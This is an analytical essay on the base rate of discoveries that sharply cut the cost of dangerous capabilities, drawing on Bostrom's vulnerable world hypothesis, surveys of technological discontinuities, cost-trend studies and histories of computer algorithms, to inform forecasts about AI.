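# How often discoveries have made dangerous capabilities cheap, and what that implies for AI

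## What a cost collapse is and how its base rate could be measured

Technologies usually get cheaper slowly, but occasionally a single discovery suddenly makes one cheap enough for people who could never have afforded it before. If the technology is dangerous, such as one for making weapons or breaking the encryption on other people's data, the number of people able to cause harm can grow very quickly. Researchers who study AI risks worry that AI systems will produce more discoveries of this kind, and earlier technologies are the main evidence on how common such discoveries are. The best-known illustration of the danger is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

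The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where some glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough to make one. In that world, Szilard sees the danger at once but cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and ordinary scientific progress soon puts the idea within reach of any inventive student. A government that believed him could close every university physics department, but the physicists would speculate about the reason and some would guess correctly. Confiscating glass and batteries would become politically possible only after a few cities had been destroyed, and by then people would have hidden some. In the optimistic version, the survivors live under constant surveillance, without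 electricity or glass.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Under this hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely at some level of technology unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting more than a decade. He leaves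 open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Easily made nuclear weapons are an example of what Bostrom calls a "type-1 vulnerability": a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to cause mass destruction make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. Suppose five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this case qualifies. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from one release, the case would qualify, because only one group has to succeed.

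The economist Robin Hanson replied in November 2018, a year before the paper's journal publication, in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also doubted that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a good guide to how much governance the world should have. He added to the post a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality over time. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

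Hanson's request for data is fair, and the missing trend counts against the claim that mass harm is getting steadily easier. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because a single discovery could be the "black ball" he describes. Damage by small actors could stay flat for a century and then jump. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) thinks it very likely that superhuman AI would find cheap "recipes for ruin", but he concedes that well-informed people have very different intuitions about this. He would rather ask how vulnerable the world is than whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. That question is easier to answer with evidence, because discoveries far less drastic than easy nukes have also made capabilities cheap, and historians can count them.

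### What counts as a cost collapse

A capability is a defined task that an actor can carry out, such as enriching a given amount of uranium or breaking a given cipher. A cost collapse occurs when new knowledge cuts the resources needed for a fixed capability at least tenfold within about five years. Both numbers are conventions, and a fivefold threshold would include more cases. The capability must stay fixed because otherwise a way to break a weak cipher with few resources would look like progress against a strong one.

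A tenfold fall in cost doesn't necessarily bring a capability within reach of a small group. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the US bomb programme at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. One tenfold cut would reduce that to $3 billion, which only states and very large companies could afford. Three tenfold cuts would reduce it to $30 million. Bostrom's hypothetical bomb, made with glass and a battery, would amount to seven or eight tenfold cuts at once.

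A jump in performance is different from a cost collapse. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found that nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but did not clearly give more power per dollar. Total destructive power can also grow while small groups gain nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, through the invention and mass production of nuclear weapons.

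Steady decline is harder to distinguish from a collapse, because a fast enough trend passes any threshold. A cost that falls 37% a year falls tenfold in five years. The cost of training language models is an example. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for the final training run of GPT-3, published in May 2020. Two years later Meta trained a comparable model for about $1.7 million. At that pace the cost falls tenfold in under two and a half years. But newer chips, up to six times as efficient, may explain most of the difference, and chips had been improving for decades. The nearest thing to a discovery in the period was a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, which would have cut the cost about threefold. The cause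 of the decline doesn't change who could afford to train such a model in 2022, but it matters for a forecast, because forecasters can't extrapolate a discovery the way they can a trend in chips.

Release and theft spread a capability without changing what it costs to create. Spies inside the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union a year or two, by Bostrom's account, but it still had to build its own bomb industry. Someone who downloads a finished AI model pays only to run it, but the cost of creating one stays the same. A capability's cost has collapsed if someone starting from published knowledge alone can now achieve it with a tenth of the resources. Publishing a cheaper method can therefore count as a cost collapse, unlike publishing a finished product.

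### Which resources count

Money is the easiest resource to measure, but spending figures can hide a shortage of skilled people. The US bomb programme took six and a half years from the discovery of fission, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and used about 220,000 person-years of work. Scientific work made up only 8% of the spending, yet scientists were very scarce. Between 6,000 and 10,000 took part, and Ord argues that no country could easily have gained many more elite scientists before the war ended. He distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. A record of what a capability requires should therefore list money, equipment, skilled people and time separately.

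These resources partly substitute for one another. Rethink Priorities estimated that an organisation with about $2 million for computing could replicate GPT-3 only with the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do it, because they could afford failed runs. But substitution has limits, and a discovery that removes one obstacle achieves little while another stays in place. Nielsen recounts that at least two people worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons after a weapons designer remarked on how simple one could be, but fissile material remained the bottleneck.

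### The three dates

Every case needs three dates: when somebody first demonstrated the capability, when its cost collapsed, and when a small actor first used it. A small actor is an individual, a criminal or terrorist group, or a small organisation, without the resources of a state or large company. The gap between the first two dates is the time defenders had to prepare while the capability was still expensive. The third date shows how quickly small actors began to use the capability once they could afford it.

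Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives a reason to expect this order. New capabilities start out expensive and get cheaper as people refine them, so large organisations have them first. In his model, large organisations get each new capability at once, and everyone else gets it *T* years later. If the stock of capabilities grows at a rate *g* each year, large organisations always hold (1 + *g*)^*T* times as many as small ones. To take invented figures, with growth of 3% and a lag of 20 years, the ratio is 1.8. Clancy assumes that only small organisations attack, so a long lag favours defence, and faster science widens the lead. He then lets AI give small organisations some fraction of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for. If that fraction is one half, the ratio in the example drops to about 1.3.

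A cost collapse shortens *T* for one capability but not for others. The model greatly simplifies this by using a single lag for all capabilities. Only cases with known dates can show how much real lags vary.

Some dates will be blank, and the blanks have to stay in the record. No non-state actor has built a nuclear weapon, for example, so that capability has a first date, 1945, but no third. Suppose small actors took up two capabilities four and six years after their costs collapsed, and have left three others unused for twenty years. Averaging only the two completed cases gives a lag of five years, which understates the lag for the whole group because the other three have already gone twenty years without being used.

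### Rates, exposure and the missing denominator

A base rate is how often an event happened in a defined set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Some capabilities have existed for a century and others for five years, so the natural unit of exposure is the capability-year, or one capability observed for one year. Suppose someone watches forty capabilities for 25 years each and sees ten cost collapses. That is ten collapses in 1,000 capability-years, a rate of 1% a year. The chance that a given capability's cost collapses within a decade is then 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

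That figure is for one capability named in advance. If the forty are independent, the chance that the cost of at least one collapses within a decade is about 98%. Both numbers are correct, but people arguing about whether such discoveries are rare can easily confuse them.

The study also needs a rule for whether to keep counting a capability after its cost collapses. If it is dropped, and the ten collapses came on average halfway through the study period, the exposure falls from 1,000 to 875 capability-years and the rate rises from 1% to 1.1% a year. Chance matters more than this correction. With ten collapses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8% a year. Even with no collapses in 1,000 capability-years, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% a year.

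The choice of reference class can change the estimated base rate further. Suppose ten of the forty capabilities need only computation, and seven of the ten collapses happened among those capabilities.

| Invented reference class | Capability-years | Collapses | Rate per year | Chance within a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forty capabilities | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Ten that need only computation | 250 | 7 | 2.8% | 24.7% |
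| Thirty that need physical materials | 750 | 3 | 0.4% | 3.9% |

Applying the pooled 1% rate to a new laboratory technique would overstate the chance of a cost collapse more than twofold, and applying it to a new cipher would understate the chance by about as much. Narrower classes fit the case better but contain fewer events, and no formula determines how narrow a class should be.

Lists of famous examples cannot be used to estimate any of these rates, because they leave out most of the capabilities that stayed expensive. If someone lists the ten collapses from memory, plus five well-known capabilities that stayed expensive, two thirds of the entries will be collapses. The list would be the same if the ten collapses had come from 400 capabilities instead of forty, even though the rate would then be 0.1% a year, or about 1% over a decade.

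Reassuring lists have the same defect. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay on The Technium that Hanson also quotes, the technology writer Kevin Kelly claims that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Kelly searched a long list of historical mass killers and found nobody who had killed more than hundreds. For the attacks of 11 September 2001, he divides about 3,000 deaths by 19 hijackers and gets at most 150 or so each. He counts what attackers did, not how many people could have done worse or for how long. If a far deadlier capability had come within reach of a thousand people five years ago, and one such person in 100,000 would use it in a given year, the expected number of uses so far would be 0.05, so Kelly's list would almost certainly include none. His evidence is more useful for the third date, since it suggests that people rarely use the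 worst means they have.

A usable denominator has to come from a list compiled without knowing which entries would collapse, such as every cipher submitted to a public competition or every problem in a standard catalogue of algorithms. Such lists exist for only some kinds of capability. Weapons programmes keep their failures and their cheapest successes secret, so both the numerator and the denominator for weapons are partly guesswork.

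## Surveys of past technologies

The largest attempt to count sudden jumps in technology is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020. Its researchers looked for older technologies that had improved abruptly, to learn whether AI might do the same. They found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of ordinary progress. But they chose trends that already seemed to contain sudden jumps, and nearly all their measures were of performance, not cost. Other researchers have used less selective lists or cost data, and found few sudden falls in cost.

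### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The researchers started from about ninety suggested examples of abrupt change, gathered from readers and friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, and image searches for steep graphs. For each example they pursued, they chose something to measure. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, for example, might have changed how many pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day, or what it cost to produce a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and a jump in one needn't show up in the other. They often chose a measure based on what data existed.

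For each new data point, they then worked out how fast the measure had been improving before it. They usually treated past progress as a straight line or as steady percentage growth. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old rate would have needed to produce the gain, minus the years that actually passed:

discontinuity = (new value − previous value) ÷ yearly progress − years elapsed

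AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to calculate the size of a discontinuity. A measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. A measure that stays flat for a century and then jumps back to its earlier trend shows no discontinuity, because the jump equals 100 years of progress and 100 years have passed.

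AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". A researcher then called each one "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. This step matters most when records are sparse. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but the researchers may just be missing data on earlier machines.

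Estimates of how far a technology jumped ahead of its trend can depend as much on the curve chosen for the trend as on the data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) puts it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend in warship size. But warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

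### Ten jumps of more than a century

The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
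| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
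| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. The rate of these discontinuities, averaged across trends, was about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade. AI Impacts also gives a much lower figure, about 0.02% a year, by pooling the years of all the trends. The two figures differ because some trends run for thousands of years with very little data. If one trend has a single discontinuity in 200 years and another has none in 5,000, the average of their rates is 0.25% a year, but the pooled rate is one in 5,200 years, or about 0.02% a year.

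The jumps are rare but large, and on average they account for 14% of the progress in a trend. This share is more useful than a yearly rate to someone who expects research to speed up. If a field makes fifty years of progress in five, the past yearly rate of jumps will probably understate how many occur in those five years.

AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound because the researchers chose technologies and measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, and a random set of trends would probably contain fewer. But there are two reasons not to discount the figures too heavily. The researchers examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace also came to think jumps are more common than she had believed, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking for them.

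Some of the ten jumps did not come from discoveries. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped in a single day even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rockets could have predicted the jump. The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* look more like extravagant projects than results of discoveries. The German army seems to have wanted the gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and the ship never filled its holds.

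The bigger problem for a study of cost collapses is that none of the ten events is a jump in cost. AI Impacts looked at costs in only four cases, all with poor data, and found no clear discontinuity in any of them. Book prices fell sharply after the printing press, but they had apparently fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Whitney's cotton gin may have made cotton moderately cheaper to clean. Penicillin made syphilis treatment much less unpleasant, but treatment had already been improving very quickly. The fourth case is nuclear weapons.

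Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the link is arithmetic, since one year at the new superconductor rate equals 14 years at the old one, which is enough to count as a discontinuity. Even so, the pattern is a reason to expect further rapid progress after a jump rather than a return to the old rate.

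### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That increase is about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts used fuller data and calculated seven thousand years. Other assumptions about the trend still give more than three thousand.

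Early atomic bombs brought no such jump in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920, and ammonium nitrate, a cheaper explosive, cost about $5,600 for the same energy. Each additional early atomic bomb cost about $335 million and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the whole programme's $20 billion cost over the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000 a ton.

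These are weak numbers. The price of a bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The TNT price leaves out the bomb casing and delivery. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, thinks that including delivery could change the answer. One plane could carry a nuclear weapon, while the same power in small bombs needed many planes and crews, which cost far more than the explosives. Destroying a city may therefore have become cheaper in 1945 even though explosive energy had not.

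Explosive power became cheaper only for a government that could pay for the atomic bomb programme, most of which went on factories and fissile material. Anyone with $10,500 could in principle buy a ton of TNT, but the least anyone could spend on a nuclear explosion was far beyond a small actor's means, because nobody could buy a ten-thousandth of a bomb. A discovery counts as a cost collapse only if it lowers the minimum someone must spend to get the capability.

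Grace considers two explanations for why power jumped while cost per ton did not. The first is that people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so costs don't drop suddenly. She rejects this for nuclear weapons because even physicists generally thought them impossible a few years before 1945, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. The second is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. Buyers of explosives care about cost more than weight, so cost should change more smoothly.

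The wider investigation partly supports the second explanation. Sixteen of its trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities, counting the less certain ones. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. But that explanation also implies that costs can fall suddenly where few people have tried to lower them. This may be true of many dangerous capabilities, since they have no ordinary market in which sellers compete on price.

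### A list not chosen for its jumps

Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology so that he wouldn't be selecting them for sudden jumps in progress. He assumed that Wikipedia's editors hadn't been thinking about discontinuities. The technologies include nuclear weapons, condoms and roller coasters. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. This let him include jumps that nobody had measured, but it also made the results depend on his judgment, and he suspects that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps.

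He concluded that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had discontinuities that he rated as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. To compare this with AI Impacts' results, he assumed that a third of the 12 would pass its test for large, robust discontinuities. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

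To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big discontinuity. Counting from the earliest mention gives an average of 1,055 years, mainly because people had some form of flight, printing or petroleum in ancient or medieval times. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750 for any technology older than that. The 11 remaining intervals are 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. Their mean is 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that will have a big discontinuity at some point. Since 10% of technologies have one, the chance for a technology chosen at random is about 0.1% a year, which he uses as the starting point for an estimate about AI.

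The 88-year average combines two groups. Five of the waits (aviation, petroleum, rockets, aluminium and cars) are measured from 1750 rather than from the technology's beginnings, and they average 138 years. The other six are measured from the first work on the technology and average 47 years. The second group is the better guide for a new technology with a clear starting date, and it suggests about a 2% chance of a jump each year among technologies that jump at all.

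Sempere's 0.1% happens to match AI Impacts' figure, but it is probably too high as a long-run average because it applies a rate based on 88-year waits to technologies that have mostly existed for much longer. Going by the start dates in his spreadsheet, the 50 technologies have existed for a combined total of roughly 11,000 years since 1750. They had eleven big discontinuities in that time, a rate of 0.1% per technology per year. If only a third of those were large and robust, the rate is between 0.03% and 0.04%.

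Few of his big jumps were in price. New refining processes made aluminium much cheaper from 1886, and radios became affordable when transistors replaced vacuum tubes in the 1950s. The clearest price figures in his notes are for glass, which he rated only "medium". An automatic machine introduced in 1905 made bottles for 10 to 12 cents a gross (144 bottles), compared with $1.80 for glassblowers. The cost fell at least fifteenfold, well past the tenfold threshold for a cost collapse. But a manufacturer had to buy the machine first, so the lower cost per bottle doesn't show that a small workshop could do more than before.

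### Objections to counting jumps

One commenter on Sempere's survey thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless, because with enough archives and hindsight, someone can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly. Even the number of coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve. The commenter proposed asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, and gave the example of European ships as seen by the Aztecs.

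Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed jumps away this way. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, and he still counted it as a discontinuity. It also met the commenter's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it. He added that if he had wrongly smoothed over other cases, 24% would be too low. This is a good defence of his count, but the commenter's question is better for dangerous capabilities. Whether defenders have time to respond depends on when they notice a change, and if only a few specialists follow a technology's smooth progress, everyone else gets no warning.

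A member of the AI Impacts team raised the question of how cases had been selected. AI Impacts had filtered technologies in stages. Somebody suggested a case, brief research made it look promising, and data then confirmed or refuted the jump. Its 32% is the share of promising cases that passed the last stage. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look promising, so multiplying the two figures makes sense. AI Impacts had also investigated eight of his 50 technologies. He had rated seven of these big, and three of the eight turned out to have large, robust discontinuities. Three out of seven is 43%, somewhat more than the third he had assumed. Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish the two rates, since a true rate of 32% would produce three discontinuities in eight cases 27% of the time.

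The same researcher pointed out that some of the 50 categories are very broad. Robotics contains many separate technologies, so it is likely to include at least one jump even if jumps are rare, whereas condoms are a single product. The rate for one specific technology could therefore be much lower than 24%. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in five of the 21 broad categories and seven of the 29 narrow ones, or about 24% of each. These samples are too small to rule out a difference of twenty percentage points, so the check does not resolve the objection.

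Other critics disputed individual cases. In the comments on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that the type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another cited data showing that computing power per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate around the time this transistor was invented in 1959, so an invention can be crucial in the long run without suddenly making anything cheaper.

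### Trends in cost

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied costs directly. They collected yearly figures for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and sources of energy, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They modelled each cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

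The average yearly change gives each technology an exponential trend. Shocks push the cost off that trend, and their effects accumulate. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, the forecast is that the price will fall at the usual rate from its new level, rather than return to the old trend line.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past data, using six years of costs at a time to forecast the years that followed. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the errors with those the model predicts. The two matched well once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Costs did sometimes break from their trends, but not often or sharply enough to spoil the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence of heavy tails (more extreme errors than a normal distribution produces), which they should have seen if rare discoveries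 regularly caused huge falls in cost.

These estimates show how unusual a cost collapse would be for an ordinary product. Solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year on average, and yearly changes typically differed from that trend by about 15%. Over five years, the expected fall is about 40%. A tenfold fall in the same period would be more than five standard deviations from the expected one, so if it happened, something outside the model would almost certainly have caused it.

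Three of the 53 technologies pass the tenfold threshold on their normal trend, which takes a fall in cost of about 37% a year for five years. Transistors got 39% cheaper a year, hard disks 44% and DNA sequencing 57%. All three declined steadily rather than collapsing in cost. Their costs are harder to forecast than most, because the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest random shocks.

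Farmer and Lafond used whatever series were available, and most of these begin when a product is already on sale. Those series miss the earlier period, when discoveries matter most because they can turn an impossibly expensive process into a saleable product. Many of the series also cover only 15 or 20 years, so they are unlikely to include an event that may come once in several centuries.

Patents allow a much wider survey. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted more than five million US patents into 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of the patents in their data. Improvement had been measured directly for only about 30 technologies. Among these, technologies whose patents were more central to the citation network had improved faster. A patent is more central when more chains of citation between other patents run through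 it. They used this relationship to estimate a rate of improvement for every technology. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks, and most of the fastest-improving technologies are software.

This list is close to the complete one that a base rate needs, and nobody chose the technologies on it because they had improved in jumps. But the method assigns each technology a constant rate of improvement, so it can't detect jumps. Its estimates are also least certain where the rates are highest, because researchers have rarely measured progress in software directly. The estimates are better evidence of where steady improvement is fast enough to bring a capability within reach in a few years.

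### Danger and access

None of these surveys measures how dangerous a technology is. Three of AI Impacts' ten events were weapons, but its method treats a missile and a bridge alike. A list of patents would also give equal weight to tenfold improvements in hair removal and in making a pathogen.

The surveys don't measure small actors' access to technologies. AI Impacts tracked the best performance anyone in the world had achieved, usually by states or wealthy companies. Small groups depend on the cheapest version that works, which can arrive much later. For example, Sempere dates sound recording to 1853, but the first cheap product in his notes is the Walkman, from 1979. Farmer and Lafond's cost data are more relevant to small groups, but they give the cost per unit, not the smallest sum that would buy a working capability.

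## Histories of computer algorithms

Computer algorithms provide better evidence of how often costs fall sharply than most technologies do. An algorithm's task has an exact definition that doesn't change. Sorting a list into alphabetical order, for example, meant the same thing in 1950 as it does now. A better algorithm does the same task in fewer steps, so the only change is that the task costs less to do. Researchers publish algorithms with dates attached, and a programmer with a computer can use one without needing a factory. Textbooks also cover standard problems on which nobody has made progress for decades. Lists of famous discoveries leave these problems out, so they can't show how often breakthroughs happen.

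### How running time grows

How much computation a better algorithm saves depends on the size of the problem, usually written *n*. For sorting, *n* is the number of items in the list. Computer scientists classify algorithms by how fast the number of steps grows as *n* increases.

| Size of problem (*n*) | Steps if growth is *n* log *n* | Steps if growth is cubic (*n*³) | Steps if growth is exponential (2^*n*) |
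|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 86 | 8,000 | About 1 million |
| 50 | 282 | 125,000 | About 1,100 trillion |

At a billion steps a second, a computer would finish the cubic calculation for 50 items in about a tenth of a millisecond and the exponential one in 13 days. For 100 items, the exponential calculation would take 40 trillion years, and a computer a thousand times as fast would still need 40 billion years. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares the exponential calculation to guessing the combination of a lock, where one ten-digit dial is easy, four are tedious and fifty are hopeless. Faster chips barely help with such a problem, but an algorithm whose steps grow only polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of items, can make it easy.

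### A survey of 113 problems

In 2010, scientists advising the US President wrote that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Their evidence came from one kind of problem. In the example that Sherry and Thompson quote in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

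Sherry and Thompson built a much larger sample for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) to find out whether this was typical. They used the syllabuses of 20 leading universities to choose 11 areas of computer science, then took one textbook from each area for every decade since the 1960s, where one existed. From these 57 textbooks they identified 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the algorithms that solve one problem, and they traced the families' histories through 1,137 research papers.

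An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it slowed the growth in the number of steps for the hardest possible input, known as the worst case. A family had eight algorithms on average, but only 1.44 of them improved on its first one in this sense. Sherry and Thompson then turned each family's total progress into a yearly rate:

yearly improvement = (steps with the old algorithm ÷ steps with the new one)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

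About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. About 31% of families had started with exponential algorithms, so it seems that nearly half of those no longer take exponential time.

Algorithms improved faster on larger problems. For problems with a thousand items, 18% of algorithm families improved faster than computer hardware, compared with 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at these three sizes. All three rates are well below the 58% a year needed to cut a cost tenfold in five years.

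Yearly averages are a poor way to find sudden drops in the computation a task requires, because algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps. Hardware became about 50,000 times as fast between 1978 and 2017, or roughly 32% faster each year. A family of algorithms that improves a millionfold in one day and not at all for the rest of a fifty-year period also averages 32% a year.

### How the steps happened

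The maximum subarray problem shows how large the improvements can be. Given a list of positive and negative numbers, the task is to find the run of neighbouring entries with the largest sum. The dates and growth rates below come from Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray*, part of the online database that grew out of the survey. The times assume a list of a million numbers and a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

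| Year | Method | Growth | Time for a million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Try every run | *n*³ | 32 years |
| 1977 | Grenander | *n*² | 17 minutes |
| 1978 | Shamos | *n* log *n* | 0.02 seconds |
| 1982 | Kadane | *n* | 0.001 seconds |

The three improvements in this family came within five years, and each cut the computation required at least tenfold. No reduction of that size has followed, because any method must at least read the whole list.

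Sherry and Thompson use the optimal binary search tree as their example. A search tree lets a computer find an item through a series of comparisons, as in a game of "higher or lower". Searches are quickest on average if the most popular items are near the top. Trying every arrangement takes exponential time. Ten items can form 16,796 different trees, and fifty can form about 2 × 10^27. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method based on dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. It finds the best tree for every short run of neighbouring items, then combines these into trees for longer runs. For *n* items, there are about *n*²/2 runs and at most *n* items to try at the top of each, so the work grows as *n*³. According to Sherry and Thompson, T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to *n* log *n* in the same year.

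That last step is doubtful, because Algorithm Wiki's *Hu–Tucker algorithm* files the method under the "alphabetic tree problem", a special case in which only the ends of the branches count. For the general problem, UC Irvine's *Optimal binary search trees* describes a slight change to the cubic method that makes it quadratic (*n*²) by trying fewer items at the top of each run. Even so, the work for fifty items fell from some 10^27 possibilities to a few thousand steps. But the number of improvements in a family depends on which problems count as the same.

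### How often and how soon

Sherry and Thompson also calculated that, between 1940 and 2019, a family whose best algorithm was cubic had an average chance of 1.55% a year of getting a quadratic one. The chance of going from quadratic to linear (*n*) was 0.5% a year. Over a decade, the chances are about 14% and 5%. Either change divides the number of steps by *n*, which is at least a tenfold reduction for any problem with ten or more items.

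These rates are several times the 0.1% a year that AI Impacts and Sempere estimated for large jumps in technology generally, though the definitions differ. The rates are also rough, partly because an algorithm that takes *n*^2.1 steps counts as cubic, so some of the moves to quadratic were small. Every year also has equal weight, including early years when few families existed.

The wait for a family's first improvement is harder to measure, because the obvious first method often has no real date. One example is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of how to order a series of matrix multiplications to use the fewest operations. Trying every order obviously works, although it takes exponential time. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives the dates of the later methods. Richard Bellman invented dynamic programming in 1953, and S. S. Godbole used it to solve this problem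 in cubic time 20 years later. T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced the time to *n* log *n* in 1981. In the subarray problem, by contrast, the first improvement came in the same year as the first algorithm.

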